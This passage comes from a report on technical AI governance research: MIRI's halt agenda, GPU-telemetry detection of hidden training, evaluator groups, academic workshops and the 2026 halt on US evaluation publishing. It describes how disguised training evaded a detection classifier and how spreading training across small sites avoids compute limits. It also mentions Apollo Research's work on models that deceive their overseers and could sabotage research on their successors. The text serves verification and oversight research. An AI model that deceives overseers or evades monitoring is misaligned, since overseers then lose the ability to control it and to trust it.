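Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented in a footnote to the same update. She thought MIRI was better at research than at public persuasion, and wanted it to work on safety standards and on evidence that would convince scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies. She also doubted that regulation would achieve much within one to three years. In February 2024 she founded the Technical Governance Team, which gave her a way to do this kind of work. By May 2025 MIRI was looking for someone else to lead the team.

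The team is small. In 2026 MIRI listed three researchers on the team's website, and at least two more people gave MIRI as their employer on papers that year. MIRI mostly hired new people for the team rather than moving staff from alignment to policy. Of the three researchers listed, only Peter Barnett, a physicist by training, had done alignment research at MIRI. Aaron Scher has a psychology degree and previously did independent alignment research. David Abecassis was the lead designer of a strategy video game, Teamfight Tactics.

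MIRI as a whole expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, a little under half of what GovAI spent the following year. It had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it received large donations in 2020 and 2021. This probably made changing strategy easier, because MIRI didn't have to persuade new donors first.

The team recruits people who agree with its aims. MIRI's *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* advertisement offers $120,000 to $230,000 and requires no degree, but it asks for someone who wants to work towards MIRI's goals, which it summarizes as "the world needs to build an Off Switch for AI". The manager reviews the team's work before publication for quality and consistency with MIRI's broader goals.

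MIRI also ran a fellowship in 2026, partly to find permanent staff. Fellows worked mostly remotely for eight weeks, at $1,200 a week, on a project from the team's list or one of their own that fitted the team's agenda. Brewer and Barnett (2025) wrote in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* that strong applicants "care deeply about existential risk". GovAI's fellowship is about 50% longer and gives fellows more choice of subject.

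### An agenda built around a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out about 400 research questions. It organizes most of them around four scenarios for how countries might respond to advanced AI, and rates each scenario's risk of four kinds of catastrophe. One of these is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

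| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and dominate AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
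| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for a halt. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that there is not enough political will for a halt now, so they mainly ask governments to keep the option open. They argue that people less worried about extinction should also want this machinery, because it would help governments keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

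The case against the other scenarios follows from the belief that alignment is hard. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference whether the US or China builds one first, and a national project only speeds up the disaster. A reader who expects alignment to be fairly easy would lower the "High" for loss of control in the second row. That reader might still worry about the ratings for war and lock-in, so the argument for an Off Switch would be weaker but would still have some force.

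The ratings are the opinions of two people, and they apply only to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the risk columns don't include the chance of failure. If countries tried to agree on a halt and failed, the world would end up in one of the table's other scenarios, possibly with less time and less trust. A government deciding where to spend its effort also needs an estimate of how likely a halt is to fail.

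Many of the questions only make sense for someone who may want to stop AI development. While UK AISI asks how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, Barnett and Scher ask which capabilities would make a halt impossible if a developer openly released a model that had them. They also ask whether the US is far enough ahead of China to pause alone at first, and how long a country that broke an agreement would need to build secret data centers.

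Chips are central to the agenda because training advanced models takes thousands of them, they are easy to count, and few companies make them. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI. They therefore also ask what else governments could control, such as the work of the relatively few people who know how to build frontier models.

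### Can an inspector tell what a chip is doing?

Scher and Thiergart had already worked on enforcement in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report first published in November 2024. They would ideally restrict AI development according to how dangerous it is, but researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to measure the danger, so the report uses the computing power used in training as a stand-in. An agreement based on this measure would let companies keep running finished models but limit the training of new ones, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart.

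In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia tested whether they could detect hidden training without seeing the model, its data or its code. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power use, temperature and memory use. Nvidia's GPUs, the chips most developers train on, already produce these readings.

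Training should leave a recognizable pattern in these readings. A model that is only answering questions runs a single forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A developer who hides the pattern still has to do this extra computation.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU. The chips were training a model in 867 runs, running a finished one in 352, and doing something else in 185, such as simulating physics or mining cryptocurrency. The researchers used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a chip is training a model.

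They then tried to fool the classifier. In each of five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, tested them, and rebuilt the classifier with the new examples, ending with 20 families of disguise. For the final test, they left one family at a time out of the classifier's examples and checked whether it could still detect training disguised that way. This simulates an evader using a trick the inspectors have never seen.

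| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All kinds of work in the collection | 98.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, on average | 95.2% |
| The same, including disguises designed by studying the classifier | 92.2% |
| The hardest unfamiliar disguises | 43% to 87% |

The bottom row matters most for an agreement between rivals. A government that wants to cheat will pick the disguise most likely to work, and the most effective one fooled the classifier more than half the time. Rahman and Tajdari published their code so that others could find further weaknesses, but a cheating government could also use it to test its disguises in advance. Still, disguised training is usually slower, and a large project would have to stay hidden on many chips for a long time.

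Another difficulty is that the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless jobs. If an inspector used it to check 1,000 harmless jobs and 10 training runs, it would raise about 31 false alarms and 10 correct ones, so about three in four alarms would be wrong. Inspectors could make the classifier less sensitive, but they would then miss more training. The classifier therefore seems better suited to deciding where to look more closely than to proving a violation.

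The method also assumes that nobody can falsify the readings. This is fairly realistic when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer doesn't control the machine. But a government that owns the data center could tamper with the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari say that software alone could not stop it, so the chips would need special protection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that engineers had hardly examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on. For now, the classifier is probably more useful for enforcing a domestic reporting rule through cloud companies than for policing a treaty.

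The experiments were also small compared with frontier training. They used at most eight data-center chips at a time, all made by Nvidia. A classifier built from recordings of consumer chips often did worse than chance on data-center chips, though classifiers transferred much better between different data-center chips. Inspectors would need new recordings for chips from other manufacturers.

A more basic problem is that training may become a worse measure of danger, because developers can also improve a model's results by giving it more computing power when it answers. In August 2026, MIRI published a fellow's study of this trend. If it continues, an agreement that limits only training could miss much of what makes a system dangerous, even with a perfect classifier.

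### METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research began working on governance through their work testing models. METR started as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who later joined the US institute. In September 2023 the team published a description of "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits to strengthen its safeguards once its models reach certain capabilities, and to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that month. METR has since compared the leading developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

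This was a natural subject for people who measure capabilities, because a policy of this kind is useless unless someone can tell when a model has reached the threshold. That work may also make evaluators too fond of rules that depend on evaluations. MIRI's team was more skeptical. In comments on the US institute's draft misuse guidance, it asked for more emphasis on the uncertainty of capability tests and for less optimistic language, according to MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page.

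Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Its governance researchers built on this work in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), in which Charlotte Stix and colleagues examined the models that companies use internally before releasing them. A deceptive model could do harm at this stage, for example by interfering with research on its successor, and a law that applies only to products on the market would come too late to prevent it.

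An evaluator's governance team can draw on its colleagues' experiments, but it usually needs good relations with developers, who provide access to models on terms that may include confidentiality. MIRI's team needs much less from developers, so it can recommend shutting down their main line of business without jeopardizing its own research. It also has less direct evidence about what the newest models do, so its arguments rely more on theory and forecasts.

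### Does the team test its own conclusion?

An obvious objection to MIRI's hiring is that if a team selects people who already want an Off Switch, and its manager checks drafts for consistency with that goal, its members have little reason to look for evidence that a halt is a mistake. The researchers also work alongside a campaign whose objective, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's communications staff planned to include the governance team's latest work in a newsletter meant to spread "the MIRI worldview".

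The team tests the means of enforcing a halt. It presented six papers at a conference workshop in July 2026, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). In one, Rahman found that developers could get past every existing or proposed limit on training by spreading the work over many small sites, each below the size that would trigger monitoring. The cost would be unattractive but not prohibitive. The team published this result even though it had proposed an international agreement based on such limits only eight months earlier.

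But the team rarely treats problems with enforcement as a reason against a halt. Rahman responded to them by proposing more controls, such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection. In another of the six papers, Barnett warned that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI if they wait, and recommended acting promptly. Both recommendations are reasonable for someone who already thinks a halt is necessary, but someone who doubts that might conclude from the same findings that a halt would be too intrusive or would fail.

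The team seems to do much less to test whether a halt is the right goal. Of the 19 entries on its blog by September 2026, several answer objections to its proposed agreement, such as that countries would cheat or refuse to join. Judging by the titles and summaries, none covers whether alignment might succeed without a halt, or whether a halt could do more harm than good. The 2025 agenda does discuss the danger that central control over chips could help a dictator, but as a problem to solve while designing the halt.

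The best reply to the objection is that the team states its premises openly. Barnett and Scher end their agenda with a list of assumptions that readers may reject, including that a halt is politically feasible, that alignment is hard and that defensive technology will often be inadequate. An outsider can change one of these and see whether the conclusion changes. A think tank that chose its subjects to suit a donor or the current government would be harder to check, because it might never publish its reasons. Naci Cankaya, another member of the team, went further in his working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), deliberately making definite claims so that experts would correct them.

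Much of the technical work doesn't depend on the premises. People who want a halt and people who only want large training runs reported both need to know whether a classifier can recognize hidden training. Cankaya's paper on reproducing a model's outputs exactly, so that an auditor can confirm what a data center ran, won the workshop's best paper award. It would be just as useful for checking a much milder agreement.

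Such teams can also study options that others neglect, such as the long halt. The US institute would struggle to justify planning one when its mandate is to promote American AI, and a company that sells frontier models has an obvious reason not to. MIRI's researchers have drafted the text of an agreement, with limits, inspections and restrictions on research, so critics can attack specific provisions. MIRI could improve on this by paying a few opponents of a halt to redo the agenda's risk ratings and publishing the results next to its own. Verification is only partly neglected by others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), and Scher was just one of its 27 authors.

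## University groups and machine-learning workshops

University researchers can usually choose their subjects more freely than staff at a government institute or a campaigning nonprofit. But they need publications to finish a doctorate, get a permanent job and win grants, and reviewers of machine-learning papers mostly reward new results. As a result, some kinds of governance research help a researcher's career much more than others.

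### Oxford's technical program

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the verification report that Scher worked on, has two directors from different fields. Robert Trager is a social scientist who specializes in international relations and the regulation of frontier AI, and Maike Osborne is a professor of machine learning. The initiative also recruits people from less closely related fields. Rivka Mitchell, a postdoctoral researcher, has a doctorate in mathematics and previously studied random networks, according to the initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*.

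In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about £4.25 million over four years to create a technical AI governance program at the University of Oxford, supporting graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Good Ventures, a related foundation, lists the grant as *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). It comes to just over £1 million a year, about one-sixtieth of UK AISI's budget. If a postdoc costs £70,000 a year, including pension and taxes, the grant would pay for 15 postdocs, with nothing left for students or computing. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND and GovAI, so a researcher who moves from a think tank to Oxford may still be working on the same funder's priorities.

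Doctoral students are central to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance Programme*, which describes its studentships as the first of their kind, meant to train people who understand both advanced AI and governance. The students belong to ordinary departments, such as computer science and engineering, and have to satisfy examiners there, so an influential policy brief would probably not be enough to earn the degree.

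Bucknall, one of these doctoral students, was previously a technical adviser to UK AISI, according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, a profile by the research training program MATS. He belongs to the Technical Safety and Governance Lab, a linked laboratory in the engineering department. The lab has two principal investigators, two research fellows, four graduate students and several research assistants.

Postdocs are under more time pressure than students. In spring 2026 the initiative advertised a two-year post on AI and risk, according to the TSG Lab. The postdoc would lead academic research and also work with policymakers and international organizations. Someone on a two-year contract has to start applying for the next job after a year or so, so a project that takes three years to produce results is risky. The advertised salary was £49,119 to £58,265, and even the top of that range is below the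 £65,000 starting salary on UK AISI's misuse team.

The initiative publishes for both of its audiences. Its recent work includes *Token Taxes*, on reducing economic risks from advanced AI, and *AutoControl Arena*, on building environments for testing frontier models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Agentic inequality* page. One project can sometimes serve both. The initiative first published a report on AI governance topics for the United States and China to discuss. FAccT, a computing conference, then accepted it for presentation in 2025, according to a co-author's *Research publications* page. The same project therefore also gave its authors a publication that a university would recognize.

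### What academic careers reward

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, received 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Its main track emphasizes new methods, empirical findings and theoretical advances. A separate track takes position papers, which argue for what the field should do, but these made up only 3% of submissions. A paper with a modest technical result and some advice for a regulator fits neither track well.

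In the earlier cyberattack example, the university team could publish a new method but probably not the score of one more model on an existing test. An official would like the team to run the same test, with the same settings, on every important model for the next three years to show how fast the danger is growing. A new test would do more for a doctoral student's career, because other researchers would cite it whenever they used it. If many students choose to create new tests, officials get many benchmarks but few long series of comparable results.

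Rules about credit add to the problem. In machine learning, the first author usually gets most of the credit, which favors projects that one person can lead. Reuel and Bucknall contributed equally to the founding paper and listed their names in random order, but most people shorten a citation to the first name, so they ask readers to cite both. Their 31 co-authors can expect less credit. Keeping a test running for years also takes a lot of routine work by people who would never be first authors.

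Academics sometimes repeat their measurements. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index has had several editions since 2023, so readers can see whether developers are disclosing more. New editions still attract attention because the index is well known. Later rounds of results from a doctoral student's cyber test would not attract the same attention unless the test had also become well known.

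Research on compliance tools suits academic careers better. For example, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), at the University of Cambridge, designed a way to audit a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The audit runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that protects its data and can prove which program it ran. This lets the developer keep its model secret and the auditor keep its test questions secret. Users can later verify that the model they are using passed the audit.

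The Cambridge team built a prototype and ran typical audit tests on Llama-3.1, an open-weight model. This showed that the method was feasible, which is enough for a paper. A regulator would also need people to maintain the software, fix its security flaws and adapt it to new chips, but universities give little credit for that work. An institute like UK AISI, which has maintained Inspect for more than two years, is better suited to maintaining a tool once someone has shown that it works.

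Israel and Gabryel Mason-Williams argue in *Reproducibility The New Frontier in AI Governance* that researchers publish quickly and rarely make sure others can repeat their results, so policymakers can't easily tell which risks deserve priority. They say this confusion also makes it easier for companies to win over their regulators. They recommend that researchers register their plans before an experiment, use samples large enough to give precise results, and publish negative findings.

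These practices would make results more reliable, but they would also take up students' time, and a negative finding is less likely to impress an employer. The paper's evidence for its warning comes from similar crises in other sciences, so it doesn't show how often AI governance findings fail to hold up. It calls on governments to demand higher standards. Those that fund academic research, as Britain does through UK AISI, could make these practices a condition of their grants, which would probably work better than asking students to act against their own interests.

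### Nine months from preprint to journal

Journal publication can take longer than a government consultation. Reuel and colleagues released the founding paper as a preprint in July 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in April 2025, about nine months later. Governments often give the public one to three months to respond to a consultation. A twelve-week consultation that opened when the preprint came out would have closed in October, about six months before the journal published the paper.

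The delay may not have mattered much in this case, because officials could read the preprint from the start. Lacking a peer-reviewed version until April was a small loss for a catalog of open problems, but it would matter more for a measurement that a regulator wanted to use in a legal case. The nine months may also include time before submission, so the review could have been shorter.

Academics are most useful to a consultation when they have already studied the question. Twelve weeks is little time to design an experiment, find money for it, run it and write it up, and a doctoral student may already have another deadline. Officials therefore have a reason to tell universities what they expect to need in a year or two, long before they publish a draft rule.

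### The workshop at ICML

Workshops let researchers present unfinished work and get comments faster than they would from a journal. ICML hosted its first workshop on technical AI governance in Vancouver on July 19, 2025. ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) lists eight organizers. Four, Trager, Osborne, Bucknall and Fazl Barez, were from the Oxford initiative. The others included Anka Reuel of Stanford, Lisa Soder of the German think tank interface, and Carlos Mougan, who was at the EU AI Office by December.

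Reuel, Bucknall, Soder and Trager had all worked on the founding paper, which described the field's open problems, and the workshop gave them a way to interest other people in solving those problems. The organizers thought researchers had too few places to exchange this kind of work. According to ICML, they promised that both technical and policy specialists would review each submission. A policy specialist might notice that an elegant method doesn't address any problem regulators have, which a machine-learning reviewer could easily miss.

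The 2025 program lists at least 27 contributions with named authors, including five talks. It omits the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is unclear. The workshop's evening social drew 225 people, according to TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025). That figure is a sign of interest but a poor measure of workshop attendance, because the social was also open to people who hadn't been at the workshop.

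A second workshop followed in Seoul in July 2026. The abstract of *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* (Soder and Wei) gives evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples of the workshop's subjects.

The table sorts nine papers and one talk from the two editions by the three functions of technical AI governance. Three of the papers are from 2025: the Cambridge paper, the reproducibility paper, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI. The talk, also from 2025, is by Aidan O'Gara, an Oxford doctoral student, and nine others, and probably presented their research agenda on governance mechanisms built into hardware. The other six papers are those MIRI presented in 2026.

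| Function | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Identify where governance is needed | 1 | How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI |
| Inform a choice between options | 2 | Whether training at many small sites defeats compute limits; how unreliable research misleads policymakers |
| Improve enforcement and compliance | 7 | Confidential audits; hardware mechanisms; requirements for a halt; checks on AI research, hidden training, data-center traffic and model outputs |

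Seven of the ten papers are on enforcement, but the sample is very uneven. MIRI's team worked on seven of the ten, including five of the enforcement papers. The full list of authors from 2025 is much more varied and includes groups from several countries. The three papers without MIRI's involvement are too few to describe the workshop as a whole.

### Quick review for unfinished work

Similar workshops usually decide within a few weeks. The EurIPS Workshop on Private AI Governance's *Call for Papers* (2025) set deadlines of October 17 for submissions and October 31 for decisions, ahead of a December workshop in Copenhagen. Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2025) allowed 24 days between the two. Such a review is lighter than a journal's, but authors can learn from it whether an idea is worth pursuing while they still have time to change it.

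Both workshops are "non-archival", meaning they don't formally publish papers, so authors can present a paper there and still submit it to a conference or journal. The Copenhagen workshop also accepted papers that had already appeared elsewhere. A workshop paper usually counts for less than a main conference paper in academic hiring, so students have good reason to present early work at a workshop and then keep improving it until it is good enough for a conference.

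The Copenhagen call shows how organizers can make governance research easier to enter. Its organizers accepted papers of up to nine pages and "tiny papers" of up to two, and gave examples of earlier work on subjects such as insurance, watermarks and standard tests. They asked for technical tools that insurers, auditors or buyers of AI systems could use, so a machine-learning researcher with a relevant method could see who might want it without first reading many policy papers.

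A workshop can also attract specialists by taking place beside a conference they already attend. In May 2026, two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held a workshop on verifying claims about AI development alongside a leading computer security conference. It drew over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Work on verification probably needs security researchers more than it needs machine-learning researchers, because computer security research routinely covers attacks on secure hardware.

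A workshop with a slower process can produce more polished papers. The organizers of a separate event in Hong Kong, planned for November 27 and 28, 2026, asked only for two-page abstracts in September. Authors can use what they hear at the workshop to improve their full papers, due by the end of December, and should get reviewers' comments by the end of January 2027 (TAIG, 2026). But the process takes four and a half months from abstract to comments, longer than many consultations.

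### Who comes, and whether the workshop continues

The ICML workshop attracted more policymakers than one might expect at a machine-learning conference. Soder announced beforehand in *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight* that representatives of the American, British and Canadian institutes and the EU AI Office would take part. ICML's *Extended Lunch Break / Poster Session / Office Hours* (2025) lists office hours for UK AISI, the EU AI Office and "CAISI", an acronym that could refer to the American center or the Canadian institute.

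The staff of a testing institute are useful for a doctoral student to meet, because they know which tests their offices can't yet run. But they usually advise the people who write laws and set budgets, so the student's work still has to reach those people. Washington is a better place to meet lawmakers' staff and other policymakers. In March 2026 FAR.AI organized a two-day conference there with RAND and two other think tanks, which brought together over 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). A machine-learning conference is better for finding a flaw in a method.

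Continuity is a more serious weakness. A workshop has no permanent staff to repeat a measurement or maintain software after it ends, and its organizers have to apply for a place each year. Neu and Paquette (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they received 247 proposals for 44 places, up from about 150 the year before. They cut the list to about 70, all of which they thought would have made great workshops, then chose partly by personal taste. They decided case by case whether to invite back an existing workshop or give a new group a chance with the same topic.

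The technical AI governance workshop passed this selection, but it could be rejected in another year even if it is good. Of its eight organizers in 2025, only Soder is listed for 2026, so its continuation depended more on a think-tank employee than on the universities that dominated the first edition. ICML could guarantee some workshops a place for three years, though this would leave fewer chances for other subjects.

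### What has come out of the workshops

MIRI's work is the clearest example of research that developed after a workshop. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis described their 2025 paper on halting AI as preliminary ideas and a starting point. About four months later, MIRI's team proposed an international agreement. One of the team's papers at the next workshop, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines part of such an agreement in more detail, though Scher again describes the paper as early work.

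The workshop may not have caused any of this. MIRI already wanted a halt and would probably have drafted an agreement anyway. The Cambridge team had a working prototype and had released its paper almost three weeks before the workshop, so it can't have got the basic idea from anyone it met there. A joint paper by people who first met at the workshop would be better evidence of the workshop's influence, but such meetings are rarely recorded publicly.

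The movement of people is easier to follow. Kevin Wei, who organized the second edition with Soder, seems to have been an author at the first. Bill Marino, one of the Cambridge authors, spoke in Copenhagen that December about the gap between AI regulation and methods for making models forget data. The same program (EurIPS Workshop on Private AI Governance, 2025) included a talk by Mougan and a colleague from the EU AI Office on how thorough an evaluation of systemic risk needs to be. The Office had to deal with that question before its enforcement powers began the following August.

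## Who decides what may be published

A doctoral student can usually post a finished paper online as soon as the co-authors agree. A government tester with the same result may first need permission from a manager, a security officer and the company that supplied the model. These three can have very different reasons for refusing, and some may be easier to persuade than others.

### Four reasons for withholding work

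| Reason | Who usually decides | Test | Can the author appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | An official with the power to classify information | Could release damage national security? | Sometimes, through a formal challenge |
| Trade secrets | The developer, under a contract or the law | Is the information confidential and commercially valuable? | Mostly by negotiating with the developer |
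| Information hazard | The authors, their employer or a reviewer | Would release do more harm than good? | Informally, if someone else made the decision |
| Political or reputational convenience | Ministers, senior officials or managers | Usually unstated | Rarely |

State secrecy has the clearest rules. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, an American official can classify something only if they can describe the damage to national security that its release might cause. The order forbids officials to classify information just to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. An employee with access to the information can challenge the decision and, if the agency upholds it, appeal to an interagency panel. Even if the appeal succeeds and the information is declassified, the agency can still decide not to publish it.

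An evaluator may learn a developer's trade secrets, such as how it trained its model or how its safeguards work. Contracts normally forbid evaluators to reveal these, and the public's interest in the information may not excuse doing so. But a bad result isn't a trade secret just because it could drive customers away. A contract that lets the developer approve the whole report therefore also lets it block findings that aren't trade secrets.

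When a publication might be an information hazard, someone has to estimate how much it would add to the harm people can already do. A score on a cyber test adds little because it doesn't teach anyone to break into a network, but a working attack on an unfixed flaw could add a lot. Authors often make this judgment themselves, even though they have an interest in publishing.

Leaving the decision to each team also raises the risk that something dangerous is published. Suppose six teams independently discover the same dangerous technique, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is about 47%, and a single publication makes the technique public. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It is a good reason for teams to consult each other before release, although a single official deciding for all of them could make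 the opposite mistake and suppress something useful.

Hardly anyone admits to withholding work because it is politically inconvenient, so outsiders have to infer it. One way is to check whether a restriction fits its official reason. If officials cite national security but also withhold the mathematics scores of a model that anyone can download, security is probably not their only concern. An author whose work is withheld for political reasons has little basis for an appeal, because no one has stated a standard that the work failed to meet.

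### Release rules in each kind of home

UK AISI has become more open about the models it tests. In February 2024 it planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and to publish only some results, leaving out proprietary or sensitive information. Its May 2024 report covered five language models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers could learn that several models had weak safeguards but not which ones, so a hospital, for example, couldn't use the report to choose a model.

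By November 2024 the institute was publishing results about named models. In April 2026 it called GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual cyber tasks. It also disclosed that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. The institute could not properly test OpenAI's final fix, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute evidently has some freedom to publish such findings under its agreements, but outsiders can't tell what developers have asked it to leave out.

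Government findings also appear in system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none from CAISI, its American counterpart. Transformer took this as a sign that UK AISI was better at the work. The cards are imperfect evidence, though, because the companies chose what to include and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

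Nonprofit evaluators can face stricter terms. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report because the company had given METR sensitive information, as the report disclosed. The right to approve a report lets a developer block it entirely, which a right to review the draft for errors and secrets does not. Evaluators have little leverage to negotiate these terms, since they would usually have to wait for the model's release if they refused. A fairer contract would list the kinds of information the developer can remove, set a deadline and let the evaluator mark each deletion.

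Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. The Commission had members of the scientific panel sign declarations of confidentiality before they started work, which could be awkward for the many academics among them. A member who learns from confidential documents that a model's safeguards don't work can't put that in a paper, and may find it hard to prove that a later paper on the same weakness drew only on public sources. Anyone can request Commission documents under the EU's transparency law and take a refusal to the European Ombudsman or the courts, but a newer model may have replaced the one they asked about by the time they succeed.

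RAND's reports go through a quality review, which checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. An author can answer the reviewers with better evidence. Work for a defense or intelligence client may also need a security review, where the strength of the evidence doesn't matter, so a study could pass the quality review and still go unpublished.

MIRI went furthest towards secrecy. In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed by default", so staff needed a specific reason to publish a result. MIRI worried that its insights could help others build dangerous AI sooner. It also wanted researchers to explore ideas without having to ask whether each one was safe to share. In 2020 Soares wrote that the research program had largely failed, but because most of the work was unpublished, outsiders couldn't learn from it or judge whether MIRI had given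 up too early. MIRI's governance team publishes its work, which it must do to persuade governments.

University researchers usually decide for themselves what to publish. Under a US presidential directive from 1985, federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if a result needs protection for national security, the government should classify it. In principle, this stops officials from informally asking a professor to keep quiet. A company that gives academics early access to a model can still impose confidentiality terms. These are especially risky for doctoral students, because their examiners must be allowed to read the work they submit.

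### The American publication halt

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the US institute, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its evaluations. According to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article of June 9, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, asked for the halt while the government implemented an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. CAISI continued to test models and coordinate with other agencies.

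The order helps explain the request. According to Budd (2026), a letter to the White House from the Republican senator Ted Budd, the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. An official setting up this process could reasonably want other agencies to wait before publishing overlapping results. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, according to the Journal, and both explanations could be true.

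White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She didn't address the halt.

On June 26, Budd wrote in protest to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the NSA but argued that open findings help later researchers. He pointed out that the center's work on DeepSeek had alerted American businesses to security flaws in Chinese models. Neither official seems to have replied publicly.

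The dates of the center's publications help to establish how complete the halt was.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | The institute and UK AISI publish joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
| September 30, 2025 | The center publishes its evaluation of three DeepSeek models |
| After November 6, 2025 | It publishes its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
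| May 1, 2026 | It publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order |
| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| June 26 | Budd asks the White House to let the center publish |
| July 17 | The center publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July 23 | The center and UK AISI publish a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
| August 12 | They update the Kimi K3 assessment |

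The complete halt lasted about six weeks at most. According to CAISI (2026), the center finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, 45 days after Trump signed the order and 38 days after the Journal's story. That isn't a long gap by the center's standards. In the seven months between its two DeepSeek reports, it seems to have published only one other evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking, so someone who had missed the Journal's story might not have noticed the halt.

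The July releases are also fairly detailed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and gives scores on nine capability benchmarks, with error margins and test settings. It is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, the day it was released, so someone was still editing it that day.

The second release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered a more sensitive result. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once given initial access. They published this four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. By then the officials had either lifted the halt or allowed exceptions, but they don't seem to have announced which.

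On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. This overlooks the July releases but may be accurate for the autumn. In late November the center's page on NIST's website still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news. The page didn't list the center's work on Kimi K3, so it may have left out other publications too.

The more lasting change may be in what the reports cover. In 2025 the center found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on this. In a letter to the commerce secretary on August 13, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that results on manipulated outputs "are no longer being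 published". House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026) also describes a halt to publishing findings about propaganda and censorship, not to all evaluations.

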